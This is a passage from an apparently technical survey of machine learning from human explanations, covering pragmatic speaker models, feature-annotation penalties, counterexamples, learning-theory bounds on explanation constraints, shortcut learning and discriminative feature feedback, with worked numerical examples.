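where {e} is the set of explanations and 𝓘 is an interpretation function, which a designer can write or a system can learn. They include methods that penalise a network for using the wrong features, methods that translate text directly into parameters, and methods that turn explanations into rules for labelling more examples. All of these assume that 𝓘 is right about what the explanations imply. A likelihood is one way to define it: multiply the original prior by P(e | θ, x, y) for each explanation. A constraint sets 𝓘 to zero for every network it excludes.

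The same information can sometimes fill more than one role. Hase and Bansal imagine a student who fits a straight line through the origin to some data points. A teacher who wants a steeper line can add a copy of a data point with a higher target or change the student's prior for the slope. Both methods can produce exactly the same line. In another example, the slope depends on a yes-or-no feature. The predictions are equally good whether the model receives that feature as an input or a designer uses it to set the prior for the slope. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that these cases are simple and that the argument would need more work for language models. They consider explanations most promising as inputs, although their own method of this kind solved an artificial task but did not improve results on any of three real datasets.

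Only the third role requires a semantics that someone could write down and check. When an explanation is used as a target or an input, the training process determines how it affects the answers, and the designer has to test the model to find out what that effect is.

### What the teacher's choice of words adds

A teacher who could have mentioned the ring and didn't may have given the learner some information by leaving it out. Speaker models calculate how much. The best known is the rational speech acts framework from cognitive science, which Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, apply to teaching artificial agents. It has three steps, where u is what the teacher says:

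- A literal listener keeps the hypotheses of which u is true: L₀(h | u) ∝ P(h) if u is true of h, and 0 otherwise.
- A speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the correct hypothesis: S₁(u | h) ∝ L₀(h | u)^β, where β measures how consistently the speaker picks the most informative words.
- A pragmatic listener works backwards from the words to the hypothesis: L₁(h | u) ∝ S₁(u | h) P(h).

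Suppose a poisonous mushroom has white gills and a ring, and the learner has narrowed the rule to two equally probable candidates. Either white gills alone make a mushroom poisonous, or white gills and a ring are both required. The teacher can explain the label "poisonous" with "gills" or with "gills and ring". "Gills" is true under both rules, in the sense that the gills matter, but "gills and ring" is true only under the second.

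The teacher says "gills". A literal listener learns nothing from this and gives the gills-only rule a probability of 1/2. For the pragmatic listener, take β = 1. Under the gills-only rule the teacher has only one true explanation to give, so the probability of "gills" is 1. Under the other rule, "gills" would lead a literal listener to the correct rule with probability 1/2 and "gills and ring" would do so with probability 1. The teacher therefore chooses them in the ratio 1 to 2, and the probability of "gills" is 1/3. The pragmatic listener's probability for the gills-only rule is

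$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12} = \frac34$$

For other values of β it is (1 + 2^β)/(2 + 2^β). A teacher who picks at random among the true explanations (β = 0) already brings it to 2/3, and at β = 3 it is 9/10.

Teachers also save effort. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on explanations that help people find their way, describes speakers as weighing communicative success against drawbacks such as length. If the effort of mentioning the ring halves the relative probability of "gills and ring", the teacher uses the two explanations equally often under the second rule, and the listener's probability falls from 3/4 to 2/3. If the teacher always names the gills alone, "gills" has a probability of 1 under both rules, and the listener is back at 1/2. How much the listener learns from "gills", if anything, therefore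 depends on the teacher's habits.

Jeon and colleagues reach the same model, rational speech acts, from the study of rewards. They interpret an instruction to a robot as the set of all behaviours consistent with it. A robot that stands still obeys "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. This inference follows from the formula once the robot treats the instruction as a choice among possible sentences. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that the type of feedback is a choice. A person who switches the robot off has chosen not to correct it or talk to it. By the same logic, a teacher who explains only one label out of fifty may be indicating that this case is unusual.

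Sumers and colleagues change what the speaker is trying to achieve. Their speaker is a guide who wants a mushroom forager to end up with good mushrooms, and can offer one of two kinds of sentence. An instruction names an action, such as taking the spotted red one. A description gives the value of a feature, such as blue being worth −2. What helps most depends on the horizon H, the number of choices the forager will make after hearing it:

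$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

Here U_present is the reward the forager can expect in the current patch of mushrooms, and U_future is the average expected reward over patches that might come later. In simulations, instructions did better when the forager faced only the current patch, and descriptions did better at longer horizons. With a long enough horizon, the simulated guide described the value of green, which was irrelevant to the current patch but the most useful information for later ones.

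People behaved much like the simulated guide. In an experiment, 99 participants chose a total of 2,772 sentences from menus to advise tourists. They preferred instructions for tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions for those who would go on to others. They departed from the model by regularly choosing the true description even when it led to a lower reward. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should sometimes exaggerate, for instance by saying spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. An explanation of a label works more like a description than an instruction, because it can apply to cases other than the one being labeled.

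### When the learner is wrong about the teacher

A pragmatic learner can become confident in a wrong rule when a teacher doesn't choose words as the learner expects. Suppose mushrooms are poisonous only when they have both white gills and a ring, but a hurried annotator always writes just "gills". With β = 1, each explanation triples the odds in favour of the wrong rule, that white gills alone make a mushroom poisonous. After five mushrooms with both features, the learner gives this rule a probability of 243/244, or 99.6%, although the annotator's explanations contain no information about the ring. A literal learner would still give it a probability of 1/2.

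The next table compares the two learners after a single explanation. Each starts with one bit of uncertainty, since there are two equally probable rules. The figures are the average change in log₂ of the probability the learner gives to the correct rule, so a gain of one bit would mean certainty and a negative figure means the explanation did harm.

| | Literal learner | Learner that assumes an informative teacher |
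|---|---|---|
| Informative teacher | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Teacher who always names the gills alone | 0 | −0.21 |

A pragmatic learner gains 0.13 bits over a literal one if it is right about the teacher and loses 0.21 if it is wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove a general version of this asymmetry for any task in which the teacher and the learner share the same payoff U. Let T be a teacher who isn't adapting to the learner, L the learner that does best with T, T′ a teacher who adapts to L, and L′ the learner that does best with T′. From the worst pairing to the best, the payoffs are then

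$$U(T, L') \le U(T, L) \le U(T', L) \le U(T', L')$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each learner is the best possible one for the teacher it assumes. The middle one holds because a teacher who adapts to L does at least as well with L as one who doesn't. So mistaking a literal teacher for an informative one is never better than the opposite mistake, and is usually worse. L′ is still the best learner for a teacher known to be informative, so literal learners are not the best choice in general.

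However, their evidence from people is less favourable to pragmatic learners than their proof. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 participants who moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour was either safe or carried a penalty. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a second person would learn from their route, and they more often crossed several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show which were safe. A simulated robot then had to infer the safe colours. The literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with the participants who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. One reason was that participants varied, and the model of a teacher described only 70% of those trying to teach better than the literal model did. But in simulations, this mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy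 only to 90%, which was still above the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

A model that predicts teachers' behavior better won't necessarily help a learner infer the hidden state behind their signals. Milli and Dragan give an example with two hidden states, three possible signals and nine observations. One model of the teacher makes the observed signals four times as probable as the other does. But a learner that applies Bayes' rule with this model gives the nine correct hidden states a joint probability of 1/8, compared with 4/27 for the worse predictor. The difference comes from one ambiguous signal, which occurs once with the first state and twice with the second. The better predictor treats the signal as equally common in both states, so the learner can't use it to tell them apart. The other model exaggerates how often the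 signal occurs in the second state, but this leads the learner to favor that state, which is correct two times out of three. A speaker model fitted to annotators' habits therefore also needs to be tested on how well a learner can use it to infer the correct rule.

One reply is to treat the teacher's habits as unknown and infer them along with the rule. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that it has an informative teacher or the hurried annotator. One explanation of "gills" then brings the probability of the gills-only rule to 3/5, but repetition never takes it past 2/3, because a teacher who never mentions the ring also looks more and more like the hurried annotator. Sumers and colleagues tested this on the sentences from their foraging experiment. A listener that inferred the speaker's horizon earned an average future reward of 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener and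 0.83 and 0.91 for two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon. It even did slightly better than a listener that knew the true horizon (0.93), presumably because people didn't follow the model exactly. Most of the gain came from instructions. But when Milli and Dragan gave their pragmatic robot a mixture of the two teacher models, its accuracy didn't change, even though the mixture fitted people far better. The foraging participants chose from a short menu, which is much easier to model than free speech.

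Using the literal reading and accepting a smaller gain is sensible for labels from unknown annotators, but explanations have no single literal reading. A learner that assumes sufficiency when the teacher meant but-for necessity may be just as confidently wrong as any pragmatic learner. The proof does not cover this case, because neither learner in it makes this kind of mistake. The cautious choice is the weakest reading the teacher could plausibly have meant, or a likelihood spread over several readings.

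Milli and Dragan suggest making learners easier for people to teach. A learner could answer "gills" with the conclusion it has drawn, that a mushroom with white gills and no ring is poisonous too, and the teacher could object. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) tested a related idea with preferences between pairs of behaviours instead of explanations. Its learner reports what it has already learned, because a teacher who missed an earlier lesson by someone else may waste time repeating it. In a study with 101 people who took turns with a simulated teacher, reports chosen to correct the teacher's picture of the learner brought the learner closer to the intended reward than either no reports or reports that only summarised the learner's own belief. However, they were no better than the summaries when only the progress made in the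 participants' own turns was counted. These reports correct the teacher's mistakes about the learner, whereas the hurried annotator needs to correct the learner's mistakes about the teacher, but a learner that states its conclusions makes both kinds of mistake easier to notice.

### Fixed meanings and learned judges

All these calculations assume we know whether "gills" is true of a given rule. A computer can check this for a formal explanation, such as a short program, by running it, but something has to judge whether an ordinary sentence is true of the rule. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations, although it concerns language models' explanations of themselves. It trains a model so that its descriptions of its own behaviour agree with what it does, by changing either the descriptions or the behaviour. When training changes the behaviour, the explanation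 stays fixed and acts as feedback. Both kinds of training need a consistency function, φ, which scores how well an explanation predicts a piece of behaviour.

In the first experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. The explanation was a short program that gave this probability, and φ was the log-probability the program assigned to the model's own simulated flips, so anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same score. For instance, if a coin comes up heads seven times in ten, a stated probability of 0.7 makes that sequence about 2.3 times as probable as a stated probability of 0.5.

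The model saw the correct programs for 50 coins and only flips for the rest. Before consistency training, it could imitate the other coins but not describe them. Pres and colleagues measured the match between stated and true probabilities with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and negative if the statements are worse than always giving the average. Consistency training on 40 of the coins raised their R² from −0.40 to 0.60. On ten coins this training never used, R² reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model that had seen the correct programs for the other 90.

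The second experiment used rules in ordinary language. The model had to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, such as attempts to elicit hate speech. No program can execute such a rule, so the researchers used the same language model as a jury. They prompted each juror to follow a different ethical theory and averaged the verdicts on whether a response complied with the rule. If a rule is so vague that each juror has to fill it in from its own theory, the verdicts should diverge, which makes disagreement a sign of vagueness.

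Training the explanations let a separate auditing model predict refusals from the rules with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. This is better evidence than a high jury score, because training could have raised that score by producing wordings the jurors happened to accept. Training the behaviour instead reduced the failure rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, without substantially increasing refusals of harmless requests.

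The two kinds of φ also differ mathematically. A coin program assigns a probability to every possible sequence of flips, so its score can be used directly in Bayes' rule. A judge's score isn't a probability, and two rules with the same score may differ greatly in how much behaviour they allow. But a judge can handle almost any sentence a teacher might write, which is why some methods for learning from written criticism use a language model to score each hypothesis against the criticism. The judge then resolves any ambiguity in the teacher's words. If it counts cream-coloured gills as white, so will the learner, and replacing the judge with a newer model can change what every stored explanation means.

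## Explanations that mark which inputs matter

A feature annotation marks whether each part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, matters to the label. A program can compare these marks directly with what the model does, so nobody has to interpret any wording. But the designer still has to decide what a mark requires of the model, and researchers have made very different choices.

A teacher can highlight the parts of an input that matter or mark the parts that don't, such as the background of a photograph. A designer can turn a highlight into the second kind of annotation by treating everything unmarked as irrelevant. But annotators often leave relevant words unmarked, so this adds a claim they may not have made.

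### What a mark requires of the model

Zaidan and colleagues used each highlighted phrase in a film review to make a contrast example, a copy of the review without that phrase. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which adds up a weight for every word in the text and tries to keep the two classes well apart. They added a condition for each contrast example:

$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \ge \mu(1-\xi)$$

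Here x is the review, v the copy, y the label (+1 or −1) and w the list of weights. Removing the phrase must lower the score for the correct label by at least μ, though ξ allows exceptions with a penalty. This is a weak form of but-for necessity, because the score must fall but the classifier's answer need not change. Words outside the highlight can also affect the score, which fits the guidelines, since they did not require annotators to mark everything.

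The condition also gives each mark a direction that the mark alone lacks, since the phrase has to count in favour of the label. When two of the researchers annotated the same review, one marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call it favourable. The other, who misjudged the review, marked part of the same passage as a reason to call it unfavourable.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had the teacher mark irrelevant inputs instead. Their method uses the input gradient, which measures how fast a model's output changes when each input changes slightly. They trained neural networks to reduce this loss:

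$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term falls as the network gives more probability ŷ to the correct classes, and the last keeps its parameters θ small. In the middle term, A is 1 if the teacher marked input d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. A mark is taken to mean that slightly changing that input in that example does not change the output. Ross and colleagues shrink the irrelevant gradients because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be.

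The penalty is slightly weaker than this reading suggests. In a two-class model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability p, the middle term is λ₁w²(1 − 2p)² for a marked input with weight w. This is close to λ₁w² when p is near 0 or 1, but it is zero when p is 1/2, however large the weight.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) presents CAIPI, a method that collects the marks interactively from the user. The program picks an unlabelled example, predicts its label and displays the inputs that mattered most to the prediction. It finds these inputs with LIME, which alters the example many times and fits a weighted sum to the model's predictions for the altered versions. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the display includes irrelevant inputs, the user marks those. For each marked input,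 the program makes several copies of the example with the same label but a different value for that input. It then adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

Copies of a training example that change the marked input but keep the label are counterexamples to the model's apparent reason. They mean that the answer stays the same for every value tried for the marked input. The changes can be large, and the method works with any learner because it only produces more labelled examples. Gradient penalties can also use a user's corrections, and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) includes the loss of Ross and colleagues among the methods of explanatory interactive learning.

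The display also helps the teacher notice a problem. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions with identical predictions. When the students saw only the predictions, 35% believed the system had learned the correct rule. With the display, 65% believed this when it came to mark the right pixels, and 12% when it did not.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, applied marks to the inside of a network. Their main model was BERT, a language model that classifies a text from the final state of one extra token. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each word contributes to that state. With eᵢ = 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other, they set a target dᵢ for each word and penalised the distance from it:

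$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}, \qquad L = L_{\text{label}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i (a_{hi}-d_i)^2$$

The a's are the attention weights in the H attention units chosen for this training. In one example, the first sentence has a dog swimming and the second has a dog asleep in bed. An annotator explained the contradiction by writing that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. The marked words are "dog" in both sentences, "swims" and "sleeping", so each of these four words has a target of 1/4 and every other word has a target of zero.

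Strictly, the attention loss does not exclude any rule from inputs to outputs. Stacey and colleagues set their targets at the last layer, after earlier layers have already passed information between the words, so a network could meet every target and still base its answer on an unmarked word. The attention loss therefore depends much more than the other three methods on how networks happen to learn.

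### A linear example

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The correct answer is always y = x₁, but x₂ equals x₁ in every training example. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero weights converges to the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is (0.5, 0.5). If x₂ = −x₁ once the model is in use, it predicts 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₁ = 0 for every x₁.

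The gradient with respect to x₂ is w₂ in every example. If the teacher marks x₂ as irrelevant, penalising w₂² makes (1, 0) the best of the perfect fits, and the prediction becomes x₁. Adding one counterexample has the same effect. Changing x₂ to −1 in the training example (1, 1) and keeping its answer of 1 gives a second equation, so the weights must satisfy both w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1. Only (1, 0) satisfies both.

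A contrast example uses the opposite mark, that x₁ matters. Deleting x₁ from the example (1, 1) sets it to 0, so the condition is w₁ ≥ μ. If μ is 0.5, the minimum-norm fit already meets this condition, so the mark doesn't change the fit.

| Training | Teacher's mark | Requirement | Weights | Prediction when x₂ = −x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | none | fit the examples | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
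| Gradient penalty | x₂ is irrelevant | slight changes in x₂ leave the output alone | (1, 0) | x₁ |
| Counterexample | x₂ is irrelevant | changing x₂ to −1 leaves the answer alone | (1, 0) | x₁ |
| Contrast example, μ = 0.8 | x₁ matters | deleting x₁ lowers the score by at least 0.8 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6x₁ |

A soft penalty may only partly correct a model, because it competes with whatever else the training favours. If the penalty on w₂² is nine times as heavy as a general penalty on both squared weights, the perfect fit with the lowest total penalty is (10/11, 1/11), and the prediction is about 0.82x₁. Teso and Kersting found a more serious conflict. Their corrections had little effect on a standard support vector machine, which tends to spread weight over many features. A version that favours having few non-zero weights moved clearly towards the rule that the corrections supported.

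The marks have this effect even when they are wrong. If the teacher wrongly marks x₁ as irrelevant, the same penalty gives weights of (0, 1). This model also fits every training example, and in use it predicts −x₁.

### How many labels a constraint can save

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, worked out when an explanation reduces the number of labels a learner needs. They let φ(h, x) measure how badly hypothesis h violates the explanation on input x, with zero for no violation. The explanation then restricts the hypothesis class H to the hypotheses whose average violation is at most a tolerance τ:

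$$H_\tau = \{h \in H : \mathbb{E}_x[\phi(h,x)] \le \tau\}$$

To compare the two classes, they use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Let σ₁ to σₙ be the results of fair coin flips, each +1 or −1. Then

$$R_n(H) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big]$$

For rules that answer +1 or −1, a class with a single rule has complexity 0 and a class that can match every pattern of flips has complexity 1. The class {always +1, always −1} has complexity 1/2 on two inputs, because one of its rules matches both flips when they agree, which is half the time, and both rules score zero otherwise. A class that can fit noise easily needs more labels before a good fit is evidence that a rule will predict well on new inputs.

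Suppose the learner picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors among those that meet the constraint on k explained examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new data is then at most

$$\text{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon}) + 2R_n(H_{\tau+\varepsilon}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of labels, h* is the best hypothesis in the class given by its subscript, and ε shrinks as k grows. Without explanations, the bound has the same form but uses the whole of H. The explanation lowers the middle term by shrinking the class. It may raise the first term, if the best hypothesis in H is among those excluded.

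The number of labels saved by marking irrelevant inputs can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose a linear model's weight vector has length at most B, and inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. With n labels, the usual bound on the complexity of such models is B/√n. If correct marks leave only r of the d features, the bound becomes B√(r/d)/√n. Marks that reduce 100 features to 10 therefore give the same bound with a tenth of the labels.

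Pukdee and colleagues consider explanations that give the approximate gradient of the correct model. For a linear model with many features, an explanation that fixes the direction of the weights to within an angle τ multiplies the bound by about sin τ. With 100 features, knowing the direction to within 30 degrees halves the bound, as would having four times as many labels. Explanations help less readily with neural networks. For a two-layer network with m hidden units and output weights that total at most B, the new bound improves on the standard one only if the gradient is less than 2B/(3m) from the correct one at almost every possible input. With 100 hidden units and B = 10, that distance is 0.067.

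The gain vanishes if the tolerance is loose, because the constraint then excludes almost no hypotheses. It also vanishes if there are few explained examples, because the learner cannot determine which hypotheses meet the constraint in general. Even with a precise constraint and many explanations, the gain goes to zero as the number of labels grows, because the complexity of both classes goes to zero. More labels do not remove the error that a false explanation introduces, but when labels are scarce, a slightly wrong explanation may still be worth using, since it can reduce the second term of the bound by more than it raises the first.

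These bounds also assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. In the linear example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both make no errors as long as x₂ equals x₁. The theory therefore covers how many labels an explanation can save, but not how it can correct a model's reliance on a shortcut that later stops working.

### Gains on new kinds of data

Katakkar, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, measured the two benefits separately. They trained models on film reviews with highlights, then tested them on other film reviews and on other kinds of text, including Yelp restaurant reviews and Amazon product reviews. With 1,200 training reviews, adding the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues raised a support vector machine's accuracy on film reviews from 75.2% to 79.1%, which was not a significant difference.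 Accuracy rose from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp and from 50.9% to 68.7% on Amazon.

The pattern was similar for ELECTRA, a pretrained language model. In the most effective method, one network picked out the words that a person would probably mark, and another classified the review from those words alone. This enforces the strongest interpretation of a highlight, that no unmarked word matters. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 94.7% on Yelp, stayed at about 93% on film reviews, and did not improve on tweets. Training one network to predict both the label and the marks raised accuracy on Yelp and Amazon by about six points, even when only a quarter of the reviews had highlights.

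Highlights did not help on sentence pairs from E-SNLI. With the method that discards unmarked words, ELECTRA's score on a collection of pairs from other sources fell from 86.5 to 77.1. Katakkar and colleagues point out that annotators had marked about 21% of the different words in the film reviews at least once, but about 80% of those in the sentence pairs. The marked words in E-SNLI tend to matter only in combination, so the learner can apply little of what it learns from them to other pairs.

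The attention loss did better on the same task. Stacey and colleagues trained on about 550,000 sentence pairs and averaged the results over 25 runs. BERT's accuracy on pairs like those in the training data rose from 89.77% to 90.17%. It rose by 0.84 and 0.91 points on two test sets from other sources, and by 1.59 points, from 56.83%, on HANS, a set of pairs on which common shortcuts fail. It didn't improve on another deliberately difficult set. When they shuffled the marks within each sentence, accuracy on pairs like the training data was 89.50%, lower than with no marks at all. The improvement therefore came from the position of the marks and not merely from the extra penalty. It was small, however, and a stronger model, DeBERTa, gained only 0.1 points on pairs like the training data.

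Katakkar and colleagues note that Stacey and colleagues' result conflicts with their own, and suggest that the difference in method might explain it. They trained their models to predict which words people would mark, whereas Stacey and colleagues only adjusted attention. Katakkar and colleagues also used a far smaller training set (6,318 pairs), so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible.

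### Passing the check and keeping the shortcut

A gradient penalty checks the model only at the training examples, and only for slight changes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always both 1 or both −1 in training, and the model is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12 x_2(3 - x_2^2) + \tfrac12 x_1(x_1^2-1)$$

This model gives the right answer, x₁, for both training examples. Its gradient at both is (1, 0), like the correct rule's, so a penalty on the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero. Yet given x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, it outputs −1, because when each input is either 1 or −1, the second half of the formula is zero and the output depends only on x₂. Anyone who judged the model by a saliency map, a picture of which inputs have large gradients, would conclude that it had learned the right rule.

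A flexible network can be flat around its training examples and steep elsewhere, though nobody would expect training to produce this particular formula. Pukdee and colleagues found signs of this pattern in two-layer networks, where those trained with a direct penalty on wrong gradients followed the constraint less well on new inputs. More generally, they argue that marks on some inputs imply nothing about other inputs without an assumption that connects them. The linear model has such an assumption built in, since its gradient is the same everywhere.

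They recommend using unlabelled inputs to extend the constraint to more inputs. Their procedure trains a second model to meet the constraint while agreeing as closely as possible with the first on unlabelled inputs. It then retrains the first model on the labels and the second model's answers, and repeats. In their artificial tasks, this satisfied the constraint on new inputs better than the direct penalty did. It also gave the best accuracy in most settings on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews. The explanations for these came from rough rules, such as one that counts "delicious" as a sign of a good review.

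Another reply is to make large changes, as CAIPI does. A single counterexample with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and the answer 1 exposes the model above. Teso and Kersting tested the idea on pictures of clothing with a small grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade depended on the type of clothing in training but was random in the test. A network trained on labels alone was right 48.2% of the time. Adding one counterexample per training picture, with a random patch, raised this to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%. A program generated the corrections, which were always correct and complete, so these results are close to the best case.

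The gradient penalty reached 85.3% on the same pictures. Ross and colleagues had earlier reported a similar success with handwritten digits, where patches reduced test accuracy from 96% to 55% and marking them as irrelevant restored it. So although a network can satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut, the networks in these experiments mostly stopped using it. Ross and colleagues also defend gradients on practical grounds, since counterexamples require somebody to define a sensible change. This is easy for a grey patch but much harder for the background of a photograph.

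The strength of the gradient penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose. Developers usually set a penalty's strength by trying several values on held-back data, but if those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, the network will score best with no penalty. Ross and colleagues suggest choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms of the loss are about equal. If λ₁ is far too large, the network fails to learn from the labels and is no more accurate than guessing.

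Tao and Shokri doubt that matching a saliency map to the marks is the right goal. They cite Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that many popular kinds of saliency map fail basic tests of whether they depend on the model. They also report that Du and colleagues (2019) trained a network so that its saliency agreed with human marks, but its test accuracy did not improve.

### From "not this" to "this"

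Marking one input as irrelevant doesn't stop the model from relying on other irrelevant inputs. Suppose the linear example has a third feature, x₃, which also equals x₁ in training. If the teacher marks only x₃ as irrelevant, the minimum-norm fit is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the model still predicts 0 when x₂ = −x₁. The teacher would have to mark every shortcut, including ones that nobody has noticed, whereas marking x₁ as the only relevant input excludes them all.

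Ross and colleagues saw a similar difference with small coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours, and in the other class neither was true. Networks trained on labels alone always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made them learn the top-row rule instead, and 50 annotated images were enough if every training batch included some of them. However, with few training images this mark lowered accuracy, because the networks could no longer use the easier rule and could not yet learn the harder one. Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant raised accuracy to 95% with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

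They also proposed a way to use "not this" when the teacher doesn't know the shortcuts. After training one network, they mark its most influential inputs as irrelevant, train another, and continue until accuracy collapses or the reasons stop changing. An expert then chooses among the networks, so the method still depends on someone who can recognise the right reason when shown it. On the coloured images, the second network found the top-row rule and the third did no better than guessing. On the digits with patches, the second network matched the accuracy of a network trained without patches, though some later ones used the patches again.

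Tao and Shokri (2025) designed their training procedure around marks that show the right reason. It alternates between ordinary training on the labels and a step that uses the marks. In that step, the program blanks out everything except the marked region and records the features the network extracts from it. It then adjusts one layer of the network so that the features of the whole picture resemble those of the marked region alone. This treats the marked region as sufficient, meaning that the rest of the picture adds nothing. Separating the steps prevents the two goals from changing the same parameters in conflicting ways, a problem that Tao and Shokri consider a main weakness of adding a penalty to the loss.

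They tested the procedure on triangles that pointed up or down, on the drawings of foxes and cats, and on photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. In one version of the fox and cat drawings, a square in one of the top corners revealed the label during training but was absent from the test. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training set | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Matching the marked region |
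|---|---|---|---|
| 50 triangles | 72.6 | 64.9 | 83.9 |
| 60 birds | 68.4 | 74.9 | 86.0 |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | 83.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| 1,000 foxes and cats with squares | 60.1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |

The gradient penalty helped with the birds but not with the triangles, and it did almost nothing against the squares. Ross and colleagues reported much better results for their patches. The difference may be due to Tao and Shokri's far smaller training sets. Tuning may also have contributed, since they chose the learning rates for their own method from several combinations but describe a single fixed rate for the other two methods on the drawings.

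Their method also made the outcome of training more predictable. Two networks trained on the same 50 foxes and cats gave the same answer to 56% of the test drawings if they had learned from labels alone, and to 93% if they had also learned from the marks. But the method did not remove the shortcut, and the squares still lowered accuracy by 17.5 points. Adding more drawings with squares did not help, as accuracy was 72.9% with 50 of them and 72.8% with 1,000. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their procedure cannot force a network to use only the right reasons.

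Whether the marks are worth buying depends on how many labels the developer already has. Tao and Shokri put the price of a label at 1.2 cents and a marked region at 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label. Training on 50 images of foxes and cats with both gave about the same accuracy as training on 500 with only labels, and cost $2.40 instead of $6.00. But 500 images with both did about as well as 1,500 with only labels, and cost $24 instead of $18.

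## Explanations that name a difference between two cases

Stripes are a poor sign that an animal is a zebra, since tigers have them too, but they are enough to tell a zebra from a horse. A teacher who only has to say how two cases differ can therefore use features that would be misleading as highlights. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) built a training protocol around such explanations in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*. They considered even simple human explanations very ambiguous and wanted a type with a precise meaning.

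### The protocol and its meaning

Discriminative feature feedback proceeds in rounds:

1. A new case arrives.
2. The learner predicts its label and cites an earlier case with that label.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that is true of the new case and false of the cited one.

For example, suppose a learner calls a horse a zebra and cites a zebra it saw earlier. The teacher replies that the animal is a horse because it has no stripes. Both sides know that the teacher is contrasting the horse with the earlier zebra, since the learner picked it. An ordinary "because" does not specify the contrast case.

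However, the learner could already see that one animal has stripes and the other doesn't. If the explanation meant only that, it would add nothing to the label. Dasgupta and colleagues give it a stronger meaning in the component model. They assume that the teacher divides all cases into m groups, or components, each with a single label. For any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of every case in one and false of every case in the other, and the teacher always names such a feature. "No stripes" then means that no animal in the horse's group has stripes and every animal in the zebra's group does.

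The groups that an explanation distinguishes can be smaller than whole classes. In one example, the learner mistakes a seahorse for a mammal, citing a horse, and the teacher answers "lives in water". This separates a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses, but it doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, because whales also live in water.

### Three mistakes with zebras, horses and cats

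The algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues keeps a list of rules, each attached to a case it has seen. If a new case satisfies a rule, the algorithm predicts the label of the attached case and cites that case. If the prediction is wrong, it adds the opposite of the feature named in the explanation to the rule. If the new case satisfies no rule, the algorithm predicts the label of the first case it saw and cites that one. If that prediction is wrong, the new case gets its own rule, which starts with the named feature.

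Suppose the labels are "zebra", "horse" and "cat", and the first case is a zebra.

| New case | Prediction and cited case | Teacher's reply | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| a horse | zebra, like the first zebra | horse: no stripes | new rule: no stripes → horse |
| a lion | horse, like the first horse | cat: claws | the rule becomes: no stripes and no claws → horse |
| a tiger | zebra, like the first zebra | cat: claws | new rule: claws → cat |
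| another lion | cat, like the tiger | none | none |
| another horse | horse, like the first horse | none | none |

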